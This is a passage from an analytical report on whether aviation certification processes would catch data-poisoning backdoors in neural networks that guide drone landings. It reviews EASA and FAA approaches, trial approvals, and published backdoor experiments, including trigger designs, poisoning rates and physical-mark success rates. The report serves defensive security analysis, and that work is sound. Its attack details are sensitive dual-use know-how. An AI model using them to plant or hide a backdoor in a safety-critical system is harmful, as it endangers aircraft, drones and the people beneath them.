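"Any protection" is slightly overstated. A company that took the wider reading of IUEI could include its training images in a DO-326A assessment, and ordinary access controls make tampering harder. But the committee is right that the standards give an applicant no method for dealing with poisoned data. Its members work for companies that would have to follow any new requirements, and companies don't often ask for more requirements.

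The committee recommended that SAE and EUROCAE include protections in the first issue of their machine-learning standard, covering the training environment as well as the finished model, on the ground and in the air. To match the effort to the risk, it proposed levels for machine learning similar to aviation's existing security assurance levels, which rise to 3 for the more severe threats. The proposed levels would include safeguarding the training data.

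The committee warned that without such guidance, applicants might be unable to show that their systems are secure, and that authorities then couldn't approve the systems. SAE and EUROCAE have since set up a cybersecurity subgroup, but their draft standard leaves security out. In its December 2025 review, the Aerospace Industries Association still thought cybersecurity needed more attention in aviation's discussions of AI.

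### What records and signatures can establish

Whichever rule applied, a company that decided to protect its training data would probably start with provenance, the record of where each image came from and who has handled it. IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American and allied security agencies, recommends tracking provenance, signing data digitally and controlling access to it. The table sets out how far each control goes. (A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single pixel changes it.)

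| Control | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each file | Nobody has changed the file since the hash was made | Whether the file was honest at that moment |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved this exact file | Whether that person was honest |
| Access control with logs | Which accounts could change the file, and which did | Why an authorised person made a change |
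| Provenance record | Where the file came from, according to whoever kept the record | Whether the first entry is true |

If an intruder swaps images on the company's server or on the way from the supplier, the hashes no longer match and the company can refuse the batch. But these controls, like an extended DO-200B, don't stop a supplier from altering its images before signing them.

Detailed records can still make other checks more powerful. Suppose 20 people at the supplier labelled 1,000 images each, everyone made honest mistakes on 1 per cent of their images, and one person also deliberately shifted 200 labels. The company relabels 30 images from each person, 600 in all, and finds about twelve bad labels, six of them honest mistakes and six deliberate changes. If the records don't show who labelled each image, this looks like an error rate of 2 per cent, which a reviewer might accept.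 If they do, the company can see that half the errors or more belong to one person and has reason to investigate. The saboteur could avoid this by working under colleagues' accounts, but access control makes that harder.

The company could also ask for pictures to be signed as they are taken, which some cameras can do. The signature would expose later changes to the pixels, but it wouldn't cover the label that gives the centre of the pad. A person or a program adds that label afterwards, and could add a false one to a genuine picture. An attacker could also paint the mark on a real pad and photograph it, and the picture would still have a valid signature.

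Synthetic images differ slightly because software places the pad in the scene and can calculate the correct label. A company with the scene files could regenerate the images and labels and compare them with what the supplier delivered, which would reveal a shifted label. But if the supplier had built the alteration into the scene files, the company would reproduce it, and someone would have to inspect the scenes and question why the mark was there.

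## What trial approvals of neural networks have tested

Companies and researchers have published accounts of taking a handful of neural networks through an approval process or a rehearsal of one. Several of these networks find a runway by camera, so they closely resemble the one in the reference case. The accounts describe unintentional mistakes in data and training in detail, but if they mention attackers at all, they mostly exclude them from consideration.

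### Rehearsals with landing guidance

EASA and Daedalean ran two joint projects called CoDANN (Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks). The first, from July 2019 to March 2020, used Daedalean's visual landing guidance as its example. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a system that spots other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), staff from both organisations, describe the second project in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* and warn that nobody should take it as a promise of later approval.

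The first project produced the W-shaped process that EASA later built into its concept paper, and an analysis of how a safety assessment could use a network's performance guarantees. One step of the process is an independent check that the developers used the data correctly and that the data meet the requirements for completeness and representativeness. This check could find the supplier's altered images if the checker looked for tampering as well as gaps.

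The landing system's failures could be rated as high as "hazardous," a severity that usually calls for level B. The project's trial approval therefore covered a use that EASA might not approve today without other safeguards.

The second project dealt with explaining a trained network's outputs, detecting inputs unlike the training data, and moving the network onto the aircraft's computer without losing performance. None of the report's chapters is about security.

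The FAA also worked with Daedalean on neural-network runway guidance for automatic landing in general aviation, and released a research report in 2022. *Runway Sign Classifier* describes the report as a practical assessment of the W-shaped process. The research included flight tests, according to Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*. Neither short description gives an assurance level or mentions poisoning, but this is very weak evidence about what the study covered.

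Flight tests are useful against a dishonest supplier because the images come from the applicant's own camera. The applicant could build a test set from these images and know that no outsider had altered it. But its training set might still contain the supplier's images.

Two engineers at Xwing, a company that was developing autonomous aircraft, and a Stanford doctoral student tried a different approach to vision-based landing in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. In their sample hazard analysis, missing the runway is a major failure at level C and may happen at most once in 10,000 approaches. They treat the network as a closed box and estimate how often it fails across the whole operational domain, weighting each condition by how often it should occur. For a landing pad, the calculation would look like this:

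*P* = (1 − *q*) · *p*₀ + *q* · *p*₁

Here *q* is the share of landings at pads with the mark, *p*₀ is the failure rate at ordinary pads and *p*₁ is the failure rate at marked ones. Suppose *p*₀ is 5 in 100,000 and the network fails at every marked pad. If one landing in a million is at a marked pad, *P* is about 5.1 in 100,000, roughly half the permitted rate. Engineers can estimate how often drones land in rain or low sun, but they can't estimate *q* the same way because an attacker decides how many pads to mark.

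The Xwing framework includes strict records, with a hash for each image and label, and a certification test set that the developers never see. Its authors argue, however, that the final model and that test set are enough to show that the model performs. On that view an authority wouldn't need the training images, which are where the supplier made its changes. (One of the three, Jean-Guillaume Durand, later put more weight on training data. He told a 2025 panel that developers must prove it fully represents the operational domain, as reported by Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*.)

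The trial reports describe adversarial attacks as unlikely to affect the image of a whole airport. That seems fair for a runway two kilometres long, but less so for a delivery pad, which one person could repaint in a few minutes.

### Making a network fit DO-178C

The DO-178C mapping by Dmitriev and colleagues is a paper exercise for a generic image network at level D. They built no system for it and don't discuss attackers. They warn that engineers need additional activities to detect unintended functions, but the warning has no practical effect at level D, where DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage.

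*Runway Sign Classifier* describes a level C system that the same three researchers then built with two colleagues. The system uses a camera on the aircraft to recognize the signs beside runways and taxiways. The researchers assign it level D if it only informs the pilot, level C if it can trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking, and level A or B if it helps an aircraft taxi by itself.

Their level C version has two networks of different designs and a safety monitor that withholds the output when the networks disagree. Different people developed the networks, and the training images came from two different flight simulators. The researchers analysed 23 objectives from DO-178C and its companion documents. They met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the model instead of the final code, and justified the other 5 by pointing to the second network and the monitor. Those 5 include traceability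 and statement coverage, the objectives that DO-178C relies on most to expose hidden functions in ordinary code.

The researchers kept the two image collections apart so that the networks wouldn't share the same errors. This would also hinder a supplier whose images went into only one of the collections, but how much depends on the monitor's tolerance. The monitor divides the area where the two networks' boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and it accepts any result above 0.32. The researchers chose that figure so that the system would give an output more than 95 per cent of the time. For two boxes of equal size and width *w*, with one shifted sideways by *d*, the result is

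(*w* − *d*) / (*w* + *d*)

A landing pad 2 metres wide, seen from 10 metres up by the camera in the earlier example, is 200 pixels across. If the backdoor shifts one network's box sideways by 100 pixels, the overlap between the two networks' boxes divided by their combined area is 100/300, or about 0.33. The monitor would accept this, and the drone would aim one metre to the side. A designer of a landing system would probably set a stricter limit than one chosen for reading signs, but the drone would then abort more landings when both networks were working properly and their boxes differed slightly.

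The project also tagged every image with the data requirements it met, such as "snow" or "dusk", so that reviewers could count the images for each condition. An altered picture of a sign at dusk would get the same tag as an unaltered one. At ten seconds per image, a reviewer could look through the 552 images in the published tally in about an hour and a half, but the 20,000 in the reference case would take about 56 hours. A check that works in a trial of this size may not work for a commercial product.

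At least one trial approval explicitly excluded attacks. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) applied their certification method to a level D network that classifies vehicles seen from surveillance aircraft. They tested the network with noise, motion blur and partly hidden vehicles, but "without adversarial scenarios". Their method combines the results of many checks into a weighted score out of 100, so a backdoor that affected only one check could leave the score high.

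### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA started from individual projects, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, whereas EASA set out to write general guidance before approving anything. The FAA held meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. Under the roadmap, applicants should use existing methods unless these are clearly insufficient, start with less critical functions, and submit only networks that finish learning before flight. The FAA counts drones among the lower-risk settings for gaining early experience, so a delivery drone could plausibly be one of its first cases of landing by neural network.

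Where the existing methods don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on an issue paper, which records how the applicant will handle an unusual point in its project. An issue paper is much like EASA's certification review item.

Collins Aerospace used this process for a function that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces a calculation that needs much more computing power. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Kyle Ford of Collins told the panel covered by Evans that the company chose a modest function because "the goal was to test the certification path itself", and that it worked with the FAA for over a year.

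Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network and its operational design domain, the training data and how the company collected and curated it, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out the means of compliance and applies to several of its technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for aircraft equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, add that the FAA didn't treat the network's being only one component of a larger system as a reason to relax the assurance requirements.

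A drone company following the same route would have to describe its images to the FAA, and that description should include that some came from a supplier. This would give the regulator a more obvious opportunity to ask about poisoning than it has in any of the other cases. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't mention whether the FAA asked Collins about poisoning.

The altitude adviser would be an easy case anyway. The calculation the network replaces can presumably still give the right answer for any input, so engineers could use it to check the training data and the finished network. No such calculation exists for finding a pad in a photograph. Bad advice about altitude is also less dangerous, because a pilot can ignore it.

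In slides from 2023, Collins Aerospace asked how a developer can show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. The question applies equally whether such behaviour is introduced by accident or by sabotage.

The FAA has also sponsored a trial at level A, the highest assurance level. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that uses cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate how far a landed aircraft is from the runway's centre line and which way it is pointing. An autopilot then steers the aircraft to the centre line. Paul, Prince and colleagues, who work mainly for GE companies, assigned the system level A for research purposes, and their report isn't FAA policy.

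Paul and colleagues base their safety argument on three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative means of compliance for software that existing standards don't suit. Intent means that the developers have correctly defined what the product should do, correctness means that the product does it, and innocuity means, roughly, that anything else in the product causes no unacceptable harm. A landing network with a backdoor lacks correctness and innocuity. But an applicant argues for each property from premises, and one of these is likely to be that the training data is sound. The supplier's images make that premise false, and the applicant would find out only by testing it. Their report has chapters on data, hazards and requirements, but none on security.

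### What the FAA asks a model to show

The FAA is uneasy about the draft industry standard, ED-324, because it focuses more on how developers build a model than on the finished product. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each and give evidence that the deployed system meets them. The table applies the six characteristics to the reference case.

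| Characteristic | What the applicant shows | Result for a landing network with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | Pass. If that data includes the altered labels, it beats an honest network |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside | Pass, unless a test image happens to show the mark |
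| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in the model's predictions | Pass, because marked pads are too rare to affect the figure |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Probably a pass, since the altered examples were consistent with each other |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Pass for small changes, fail if someone adds the mark |
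| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data covers the valid range of inputs | Pass. The altered images count towards coverage |

The FAA treats whatever the model does within its operational design domain as intended behaviour, and reserves "unintended" for inputs outside that domain. A marked pad in good light at the right height is inside the domain, so a wrong position estimate for it would count as intended. The error would still violate the applicant's accuracy requirement, but a search for unintended behaviour in the FAA's sense would miss it, because that search would cover only inputs outside the domain.

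Testing sensitivity offers the best chance of exposing the backdoor. If engineers brighten the image slightly or add a little noise, they probably won't trigger the backdoor, and the network will look as stable as one without a backdoor. If they instead paste shapes onto the pad and one resembles the mark, the output jumps by 100 pixels. The FAA's definition of sensitivity permits either kind of test, so an applicant could meet the requirement with noise alone.

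The FAA has a good argument for emphasizing the finished product. A backdoor could come from altered images, tampered training software or a ready-made model, and examining the final network would apply to all three, while reviewing the company's image records applies only to the first. But the FAA's six characteristics are mostly averages over ordinary data, on which a backdoor does no harm. An investigator can at least use the image records to identify which images to suspect.

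### Approvals since the trials

The vision network that has come closest to approval detects other aircraft and doesn't guide landings. According to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne, an American avionics maker, applied to the FAA in December 2021 to install PilotEye, which uses Daedalean's technology. EASA was to validate the work at the same time. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* reported that Daedalean first expected certification by the end of 2024 or early 2025. By June 2025 the expected date had slipped to the end of that year, and AIN (2025) reported that the regulators had completed two of four audits for PilotEye and a helicopter version, both at level C. Usually, the first two audits cover planning and development, and the third covers verification.

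While Daedalean was still seeking certification, the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wrote that no regulator had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA's first AI approval to go to a system that warns pilots they may run off the end of a runway, with traffic detection to follow. The first approval might therefore not involve a camera.

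Neither agency appears to have announced an approval of a vision network, so there are no published conditions to examine. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), which covers the agency's September conference, reports on demonstrations and pending rules. EASA chose 10 AI systems from 50 submissions for a competition, and the finalists Ryan describes are tools for helping crews weigh options, analysing safety reports and supporting certification work.

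Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, gave some idea of the likely terms in an interview, *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025). The company collects data with its own aircraft, verifies the network on a separate dataset and then locks it so that it can't change in flight. Collecting its own images would remove the supplier from the reference case, though a dishonest employee could still alter the images. Gouverneur also said that the landing guidance can recognise a helipad by the standard "H" or by a symbol like a QR code, and that unmanned and uncertified military aircraft serve as test platforms. Drones may therefore fly with this kind of network well before an authority has examined one for landing.

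### Reading the public accounts

A case report can show that a regulator and an applicant agreed on a type of evidence and that engineers produced it. It is much weaker evidence that the process would catch sabotage, because none of these accounts describes anyone planting a backdoor to test this. The choice of cases also matters. When Paul and colleagues scored candidates for their study, they gave "publishability" a weight of 9, safety criticality a weight of 1 and the maturity of existing verification evidence a weight of 0. These weights make sense for research, but they don't select for the hardest cases.

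The missing discussion of poisoning could mean that nobody considered it, or that someone did and the results were kept private. It is hard to tell which is true of the CoDANN projects and the Collins adviser. The public version of the first CoDANN report has 104 of the original 135 pages, and AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* says that only "the major part" of the second was published. Bezzecchi and colleagues outline the Collins issue paper without reproducing it. A company would have good reason to withhold an analysis of how someone might sabotage its product. EASA's staff knew of the threat by 2024, since Guillaume Soudain, who helped write the second CoDANN report, is also named as the author of the concept paper that lists poisoning as a security risk.

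The Aerospace Industries Association complained in *Securing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2024) that standards work at the time guarded against unintentional errors and didn't consider attacks. The academic trial approvals fit that description. Dmitriev and colleagues, and the team behind the runway sign classifier, published their analyses objective by objective and had no product to protect, so they would very likely have reported any search for poisoned images.

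## Experiments with poisoned landing models

The published trial approvals didn't include a planted backdoor. Academic researchers have planted many, mostly in networks that recognise people, vehicles and road signs, though one team planted one in a network that recognises landing pads.

### The landing-pad study

*An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* is by Reza Ahmari and seven colleagues, most of them at North Carolina A&T State University. They found no suitable public image dataset, so they filmed various landing pads from a custom-built drone and extracted more than 5,000 images from the videos. They used 60 per cent for training, 20 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing. They inserted a small pattern into 30 per cent of the training images and gave those images wrong labels. They then trained a network to classify landing zones and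 obstacles, and tested it on images with and without the pattern.

The network was right on 96.4 per cent of the clean images and 73.3 per cent of the triggered ones. With 1,000 images, a fifth of the 5,000, chance would normally move these scores by only one to three points, so the fall of 23.1 points is too large to be due to chance.

The cause of the fall is less certain, because the team didn't report results for a second network trained on unaltered images. An unfamiliar pattern on a pad might confuse such a network too. If it had scored 90 per cent on the marked images, the pattern itself would explain about six points of the fall and the backdoor the other 17. Without that comparison, it is also unclear whether the poisoning lowered the score on clean images.

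The 73.3 per cent is also hard to interpret, because Ahmari and colleagues describe the triggered set only as data containing triggers and give no separate success rate for the attack. If every image in the set carried the pattern, the network got nearly three-quarters of the marked pads right, and the backdoor was rather weak. But if only 30 per cent of the images carried it, as in the training data, and the network scored 96.4 per cent on the rest, it failed on about 81 per cent of the marked pads.

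The score on clean images may be inflated. Video frames taken a moment apart are nearly identical, and the paper doesn't mention keeping all frames of each video or each pad together in either the training set or the test set. If the team divided the frames at random, the network was trained on close copies of many test images.

The paper is unclear about which network the team tested. The abstract names DroNet, a framework for drone navigation, while the method section describes VGG16, a general-purpose image network, with extra layers for this task. The figures probably belong to VGG16, since the paper gives its training schedule and its parameter count of about 15 million. The abstract also mentions a framework for identifying infected models, which involves collecting images, preparing them, training a network and testing it with and without the trigger. The tester has to know the trigger,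 so this procedure can measure a known backdoor but can't find an unknown one.

The companion publications add little independent evidence. *Evaluating Trojan Attack Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Landing Systems for Urban Air Mobility* (Ahmari, 2025), a student research symposium abstract, describes a dataset of the same size and gives the same two accuracy figures, so it appears to report the same experiment. *Trojan Attack and Defense for Deep Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Mynuddin, Khan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with several of the same authors, is about drone navigation, not landing.

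### What an approval test would have seen

An applicant with this network could have shown an authority 96.4 per cent accuracy on clean images. That might or might not meet the accuracy requirement, but it would not suggest sabotage. A network that is wrong on one image in 28 needs improvement for ordinary reasons, and the obvious remedy, more training on the same data, would probably leave the backdoor in place.

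The attack would have been much easier to find by inspecting the training data. About 900 of the 3,000 training images carried the pattern and a wrong label. A random sample of ten images would include at least one of these 97 per cent of the time, and a second person labelling the sample would disagree with about three of the labels. The kind of label check that EASA's data management objectives already suggest would therefore catch this attack. In the reference case, where 1 per cent of the images are altered, a sample of ten would include an altered image only about 10 per cent of the time, so the study is poor evidence about an attacker who alters far fewer images.

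It is also unclear what a drone would have done, because the team ran its tests on still images and reported no flight under the network's control. The paper's example of a wrong label is a safe landing zone marked as unsafe, and a drone that made that mistake might simply not land.

A landing drone also sees the pad many times, and at about thirty images a second, its software could take a majority vote over 31 frames in roughly a second. If the network were wrong on 26.7 per cent of frames, independently each time, the vote would be wrong only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Like filtering, though, voting helps much less if the mark stays in view and keeps fooling the network. Tests on still images can't show whether the errors would be independent or persist from frame to frame.

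### Real marks in front of real cameras

Researchers have run video tests on object detectors, the kind of network Daedalean's runway design uses for its first stage. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), research on vision backdoors has traditionally focused on image classification, but work on detectors is growing.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to miss people near a trigger, which was an ordinary item of clothing such as a shop-bought T-shirt. They tested the detectors on 19 videos with about 11,800 frames, which varied the distance, angle, lighting, movement and crowding. For three detectors that find and classify objects in a single pass, the attack's average success rate was above 98 per cent in nearly all the general scenarios.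 Distance and lighting affected the success rate most, because they determine how well the camera captures the trigger. On clean images, the backdoored detectors were indistinguishable from detectors without a backdoor.

Ma and colleagues also tested the route in the reference case, where an attacker supplies data but doesn't control the training. Even when they poisoned 3 per cent of the data, they couldn't properly implant the backdoor in Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. When the attacker also controlled the training, the backdoor worked up to 94 per cent of the time on average. This should not reassure drone makers much, because the faster single-pass detectors, which the team considers better suited to real-time use, proved easier to poison.

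In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used a particular spatial relationship between two everyday objects as the trigger, rather than a mark. The attacker changed only the labels, not the pictures. In six videos filmed from 1 to 17 metres away, in light ranging from indoor lamps to strong sun, the attack succeeded in 95.7 to 100 per cent of frames. For the company in the reference case, an ODD that allowed only approved pad markings therefore wouldn't exclude every possible trigger.

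The backdoors sometimes activated when they shouldn't have. In scenes that nearly met the trigger condition, the average false-trigger rate ranged from 0.5 to 3.9 per cent, depending on the detector and the type of attack, and it reached 11 per cent in one video. A tester might notice such an error, but it would probably look like an ordinary mistake.

Other teams have had much less success in the physical world. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) re-examined earlier attacks and found that many worked less well than originally reported. They trained four detectors to miss road signs that carried a trigger, then compared how the detectors performed on digitally edited images and on footage of real signs bearing a physical mark. The table gives the share of marked signs each detector missed under one of the data-only attacks they tested and under their own attack, which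 also interferes with the training process.

| Detector | Altered data only, edited images | Altered data only, real signs | Control of training, edited images | Control of training, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59% | 15% | 94% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | under 1% | 95% | 62% |
| DINO | 94% | 70% | 98% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 65% | 36% | 93% | 66% |

All the figures fall when the mark is physical, and those for the data-only attack fall most. The supplier in the reference case has access only to the data, so the "real signs" column for altered data is the fairest comparison for this kind of fault. Its figures range from almost zero to 70 per cent, depending on the detector.

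Attacks that made a detector mistake one sign for another succeeded more often, about 80 to 94 per cent of the time on real signs when only the data was altered. But two of the four detectors also reported the correct sign in 81 and 99 per cent of cases. A landing system that received two conflicting boxes would have to choose between them, and a careful designer might treat the conflict as a reason not to land.

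These results are less contradictory than they look because the experiments differed. Ma and colleagues trained and tested on photographs of real objects, whereas Dunnett and colleagues trained on edited images and tested whether the effect carried over to real ones. They also used different detectors and different objects. A company can't use either study to predict a single success rate for its own network.

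*DriveByFlyBy Dataset*, by Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, comes closest to a drone's viewpoint. It contains 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames. Some of the footage shows cars with a sticker on the roof, filmed from a drone flying 20 metres above them at about 20 km/h. According to Dunnett and colleagues' summary of the accompanying study, attacks trained on synthetic triggers transferred poorly to the physical world, and Doan and colleagues then developed a method that did better. The drone didn't descend towards the cars, so the footage doesn't show what happens as a target grows in the frame.

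That growth could matter a great deal, because any mark on a pad looks four times as wide from 5 metres as from 20. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector with a trigger of one size in one position. When the test matched the training, the attack worked 76 or 87 per cent of the time, depending on how they inserted the trigger. Success dropped noticeably when they changed the size. In a related test with smaller triggers, average success across the whole image was about 4 per cent. A backdoor like that might work for part of a descent and then stop. However, the team also built an attack that tolerates changes of size, position and viewing angle, and reported that it did no harm to clean performance, so the geometry of the descent can't be relied on to protect a drone.

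Height also limits attacks that use adversarial patterns instead of backdoors. In *EVD4UAV* (2024), a dataset for testing attacks that hide vehicles from drones, none of the representative attacks stayed effective across altitudes. Ma and colleagues argue that backdoors work more reliably than such patterns in the physical world because the attacker can choose an ordinary object and train the network to respond to it. Their videos support this for people seen by a camera, but they didn't test landing pads seen from the air. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, in *MOBA*, also describe a gap between digital and physical triggers for lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

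### How few altered images are enough

The 30 per cent in the landing-pad study is far more than recent attacks have needed. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) attacks segmentation networks, which label every pixel in an image and which some researchers use to find safe landing areas. Its attacks remained highly effective with 5 per cent of the training images altered, whereas earlier work typically used 10 to 20 per cent. Zhao and colleagues altered only 1.5 per cent of about 118,000 images in their main experiment. In a separate test on one detector and one video, their attack's success levelled off once the share passed 0.9 per cent.

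The table converts these shares into images for a collection of 20,000, the size used in the reference case.

| Work | Task | Share altered | Equivalent in 20,000 images | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmari and colleagues | Classifying landing zones | 30% | 6,000 | Accuracy of 73.3% on the triggered set |
| *Poisoning the Pixels* | Labelling every pixel | 5% | 1,000 | Highly effective |
| Ma and colleagues | Detecting people, with Faster R-CNN | 3% | 600 | Unsatisfactory for the attacker |
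| Zhao and colleagues | Detecting people, with a single-pass detector | 0.9% | 180 | Success levels off above this share |

An attack with 200 altered images, as in the reference case, therefore looks plausible against at least some detectors, but nobody has shown that 200 would be enough for a landing network. The share needed depends on the task, the detector and the trigger. Ma and colleagues point out that a small number of poisoned images can pass for noisy data, because checking every object in every picture takes a lot of work.

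Poisoning a larger share of the training data doesn't always help the attacker. When Dunnett and colleagues increased the share for two data-only attacks meant to make objects disappear, the attacks succeeded only modestly more often, and the network performed much worse on clean images. Ordinary testing on clean images therefore provides some protection, since an attacker who needs to poison most of the training data risks producing a network that fails the test.

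On easier tasks the attacker faces almost no such trade-off. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoors on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. The attacks succeeded 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, with a fifth of the images poisoned, and changed by less than 1.2 points on the digits. Giving images wrong labels without adding a trigger visibly damaged ordinary performance. Some of the models were not neural networks, so replacing a neural network with an older kind of model wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. However, digits on a plain background are much simpler than a landing pad on a wet driveway, so these results may not carry over to drone landing.

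### A wrong position instead of a wrong label

Most of these experiments make a model miss an object or mislabel it. In the reference case, the network instead detects the landing pad but gets its location wrong.

The usual measures for detectors are fairly tolerant of such errors. Many count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as in the runway sign monitor, is at least 0.5. If the boxes are the same size, the detected one can be off to the side by a third of its width. A drone could therefore misjudge the position of a 2-metre-wide pad by about 67 centimetres and still score a correct detection. A company that reported only this measure would miss moderate position errors, even on pads that carried the trigger. The 0.3-metre requirement suggested earlier for the delivery drone is much stricter, and testing it would require measuring distance directly.

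Lane detection for cars is a closer comparison, since the network outputs the shape and position of lines on the road. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes tests with physical triggers on real roads, using a small unmanned ground vehicle and a car equipped with Baidu's Apollo driving system. In one test with correctly labelled poisoned images, the small vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn. The result shows that a backdoor can corrupt a network's estimates of shape and position as well as its class labels. But a road seen from a bumper looks too different from a pad seen from above for the result to indicate how often such an attack would succeed against a landing model.

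Testing the whole loop, from camera to motors, is clearly feasible. *FlyTrap* (2026) did this with drones that follow a person or object by camera, including commercial models from DJI and HoverAir. A physical pattern drew the drones close enough to the target for someone to capture them or make them crash. The pattern was an adversarial example, so the result is not evidence about poisoned training data. But a similar experiment with a backdoored landing network, a clean network for comparison and a marked pad would answer most of the questions that the landing-pad study leaves open.

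### Known incidents

None of these experiments reports a poisoned vision model misleading a real aircraft or drone. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the threats to electric air taxis and similar aircraft by subsystem. Its camera summary lists adversarial patches, optical deception and the effects of glare and weather, but no case of a poisoned camera network. It does list defences against neural-network backdoors, so the team evidently considers the threat worth preparing for.

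The absence of a known case is weaker evidence of low risk than it would be for engine failures. An untriggered backdoor leaves no trace in service, and a small drone that lands beside its pad may not prompt an investigation. If it did, investigators would need the network and its training images, which many drone makers have no duty to keep for them. However, an attacker would need access to a company's data, a network that learned the trigger, and a mark in front of the right drone, and might achieve the same result more easily by throwing a stone at it.

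## Whether a finished model can be checked for a backdoor

Suppose the company in the reference case has trained its landing network and wants to know, before the first delivery, whether the network contains a backdoor. The company has the weights, the training images and some pictures it took itself. It doesn't know whether there is a mark, or what one would look like.

### Tests on clean images

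The obvious check is to run the network on many images and count its mistakes. If the network fails on each image independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a perfect run leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the network fails on fewer than 0.3 per cent of images. This holds only if the tests are independent. A thousand video frames from 20 descents are closer to 20 tests than to 1,000, and 20 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent.

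The test images also have to come from the same distribution as the images the drone will capture in service, and a backdoor breaks this condition. If a share *q* of the images in that distribution show a marked pad, the chance that *n* test images include none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in a million and *n* is 1,000, that chance is 99.9 per cent. The company would need about 3 million test images for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one marked pad.

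The 0.3 per cent limit assumes that marks turn up at random. An attacker can wait until testing is over and then mark a pad, so the limit does not apply to landings that an attacker arranges.

The generalisation bounds that EASA asks for have the same weakness, and tightening them wouldn't fix it. If one image in a million shows a marked pad, a network that gets every such image wrong adds only one in a million to its average error.

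If the development data include the supplier's altered labels, a tight bound on the network's error is even evidence that the backdoor works. Suppose 1 per cent of the images show the mark and have a shifted label, and the bound limits the network's disagreement with the labels to 0.1 per cent of new images drawn in the same way. Even if all those disagreements were on marked images, the network would still reproduce the shift on at least 90 per cent of marked images.

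### Proofs about small changes

Formal verification replaces sampling with proof. In the usual form, called local robustness, engineers pick an image *x*₀ and try to prove that

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)| ≤ *δ* for every image *x* whose pixels each differ from those of *x*₀ by at most *ε*.

If *ε* is 3 brightness levels out of 255 and *δ* is 5 pixels, the proof would show that noise changing each pixel of that picture by at most 3 levels cannot move the pad's estimated position by more than 5 pixels. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, the proof would cover up to 7^10,000 images, which is too many to test individually.

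A painted mark usually lies outside that region. Raising *ε* to 100 might be enough to include dark paint on pale concrete, but the region would then also include images in which the pad has faded into the driveway, and even a network without a backdoor couldn't give the same answer across all of them. Engineers could instead try to prove that no change confined to a small square affects the answer. This would cover a mark that fits inside the square, but only on the images they started from.

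The proof also compares the network's answers with each other rather than with the correct answer. If one of the starting pictures showed a marked pad, the engineers might prove that the network's wrong answer was very stable.

Network size is also a practical obstacle. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* describes formal verifiers as slow and limited to small, simple networks, although researchers have applied some of them to a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. For landing, it recommends a statistical verifier instead, which searches the operating conditions for likely failures and fits a fast approximation to the results. That should find a weakness in low sun with far fewer tests than random sampling. But the search covers only conditions that engineers have listed, which leaves out any mark they don't know about.

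### Blending images with STRIP

Other methods look for the effects of a trigger. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the image-blending check that EASA mentions. It blends each incoming image with *N* different clean images and runs the network on every blend. When a handwritten 8 is blended with other digits, the network usually classifies the results with low confidence. If the 8 carries a trigger meant to produce the answer "7", the network may classify every blend as "7" with high confidence.

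STRIP measures this with entropy, a number that is zero when the network is certain and grows as it spreads its probability over more classes:

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *p*ₙᵢ log₂ *p*ₙᵢ

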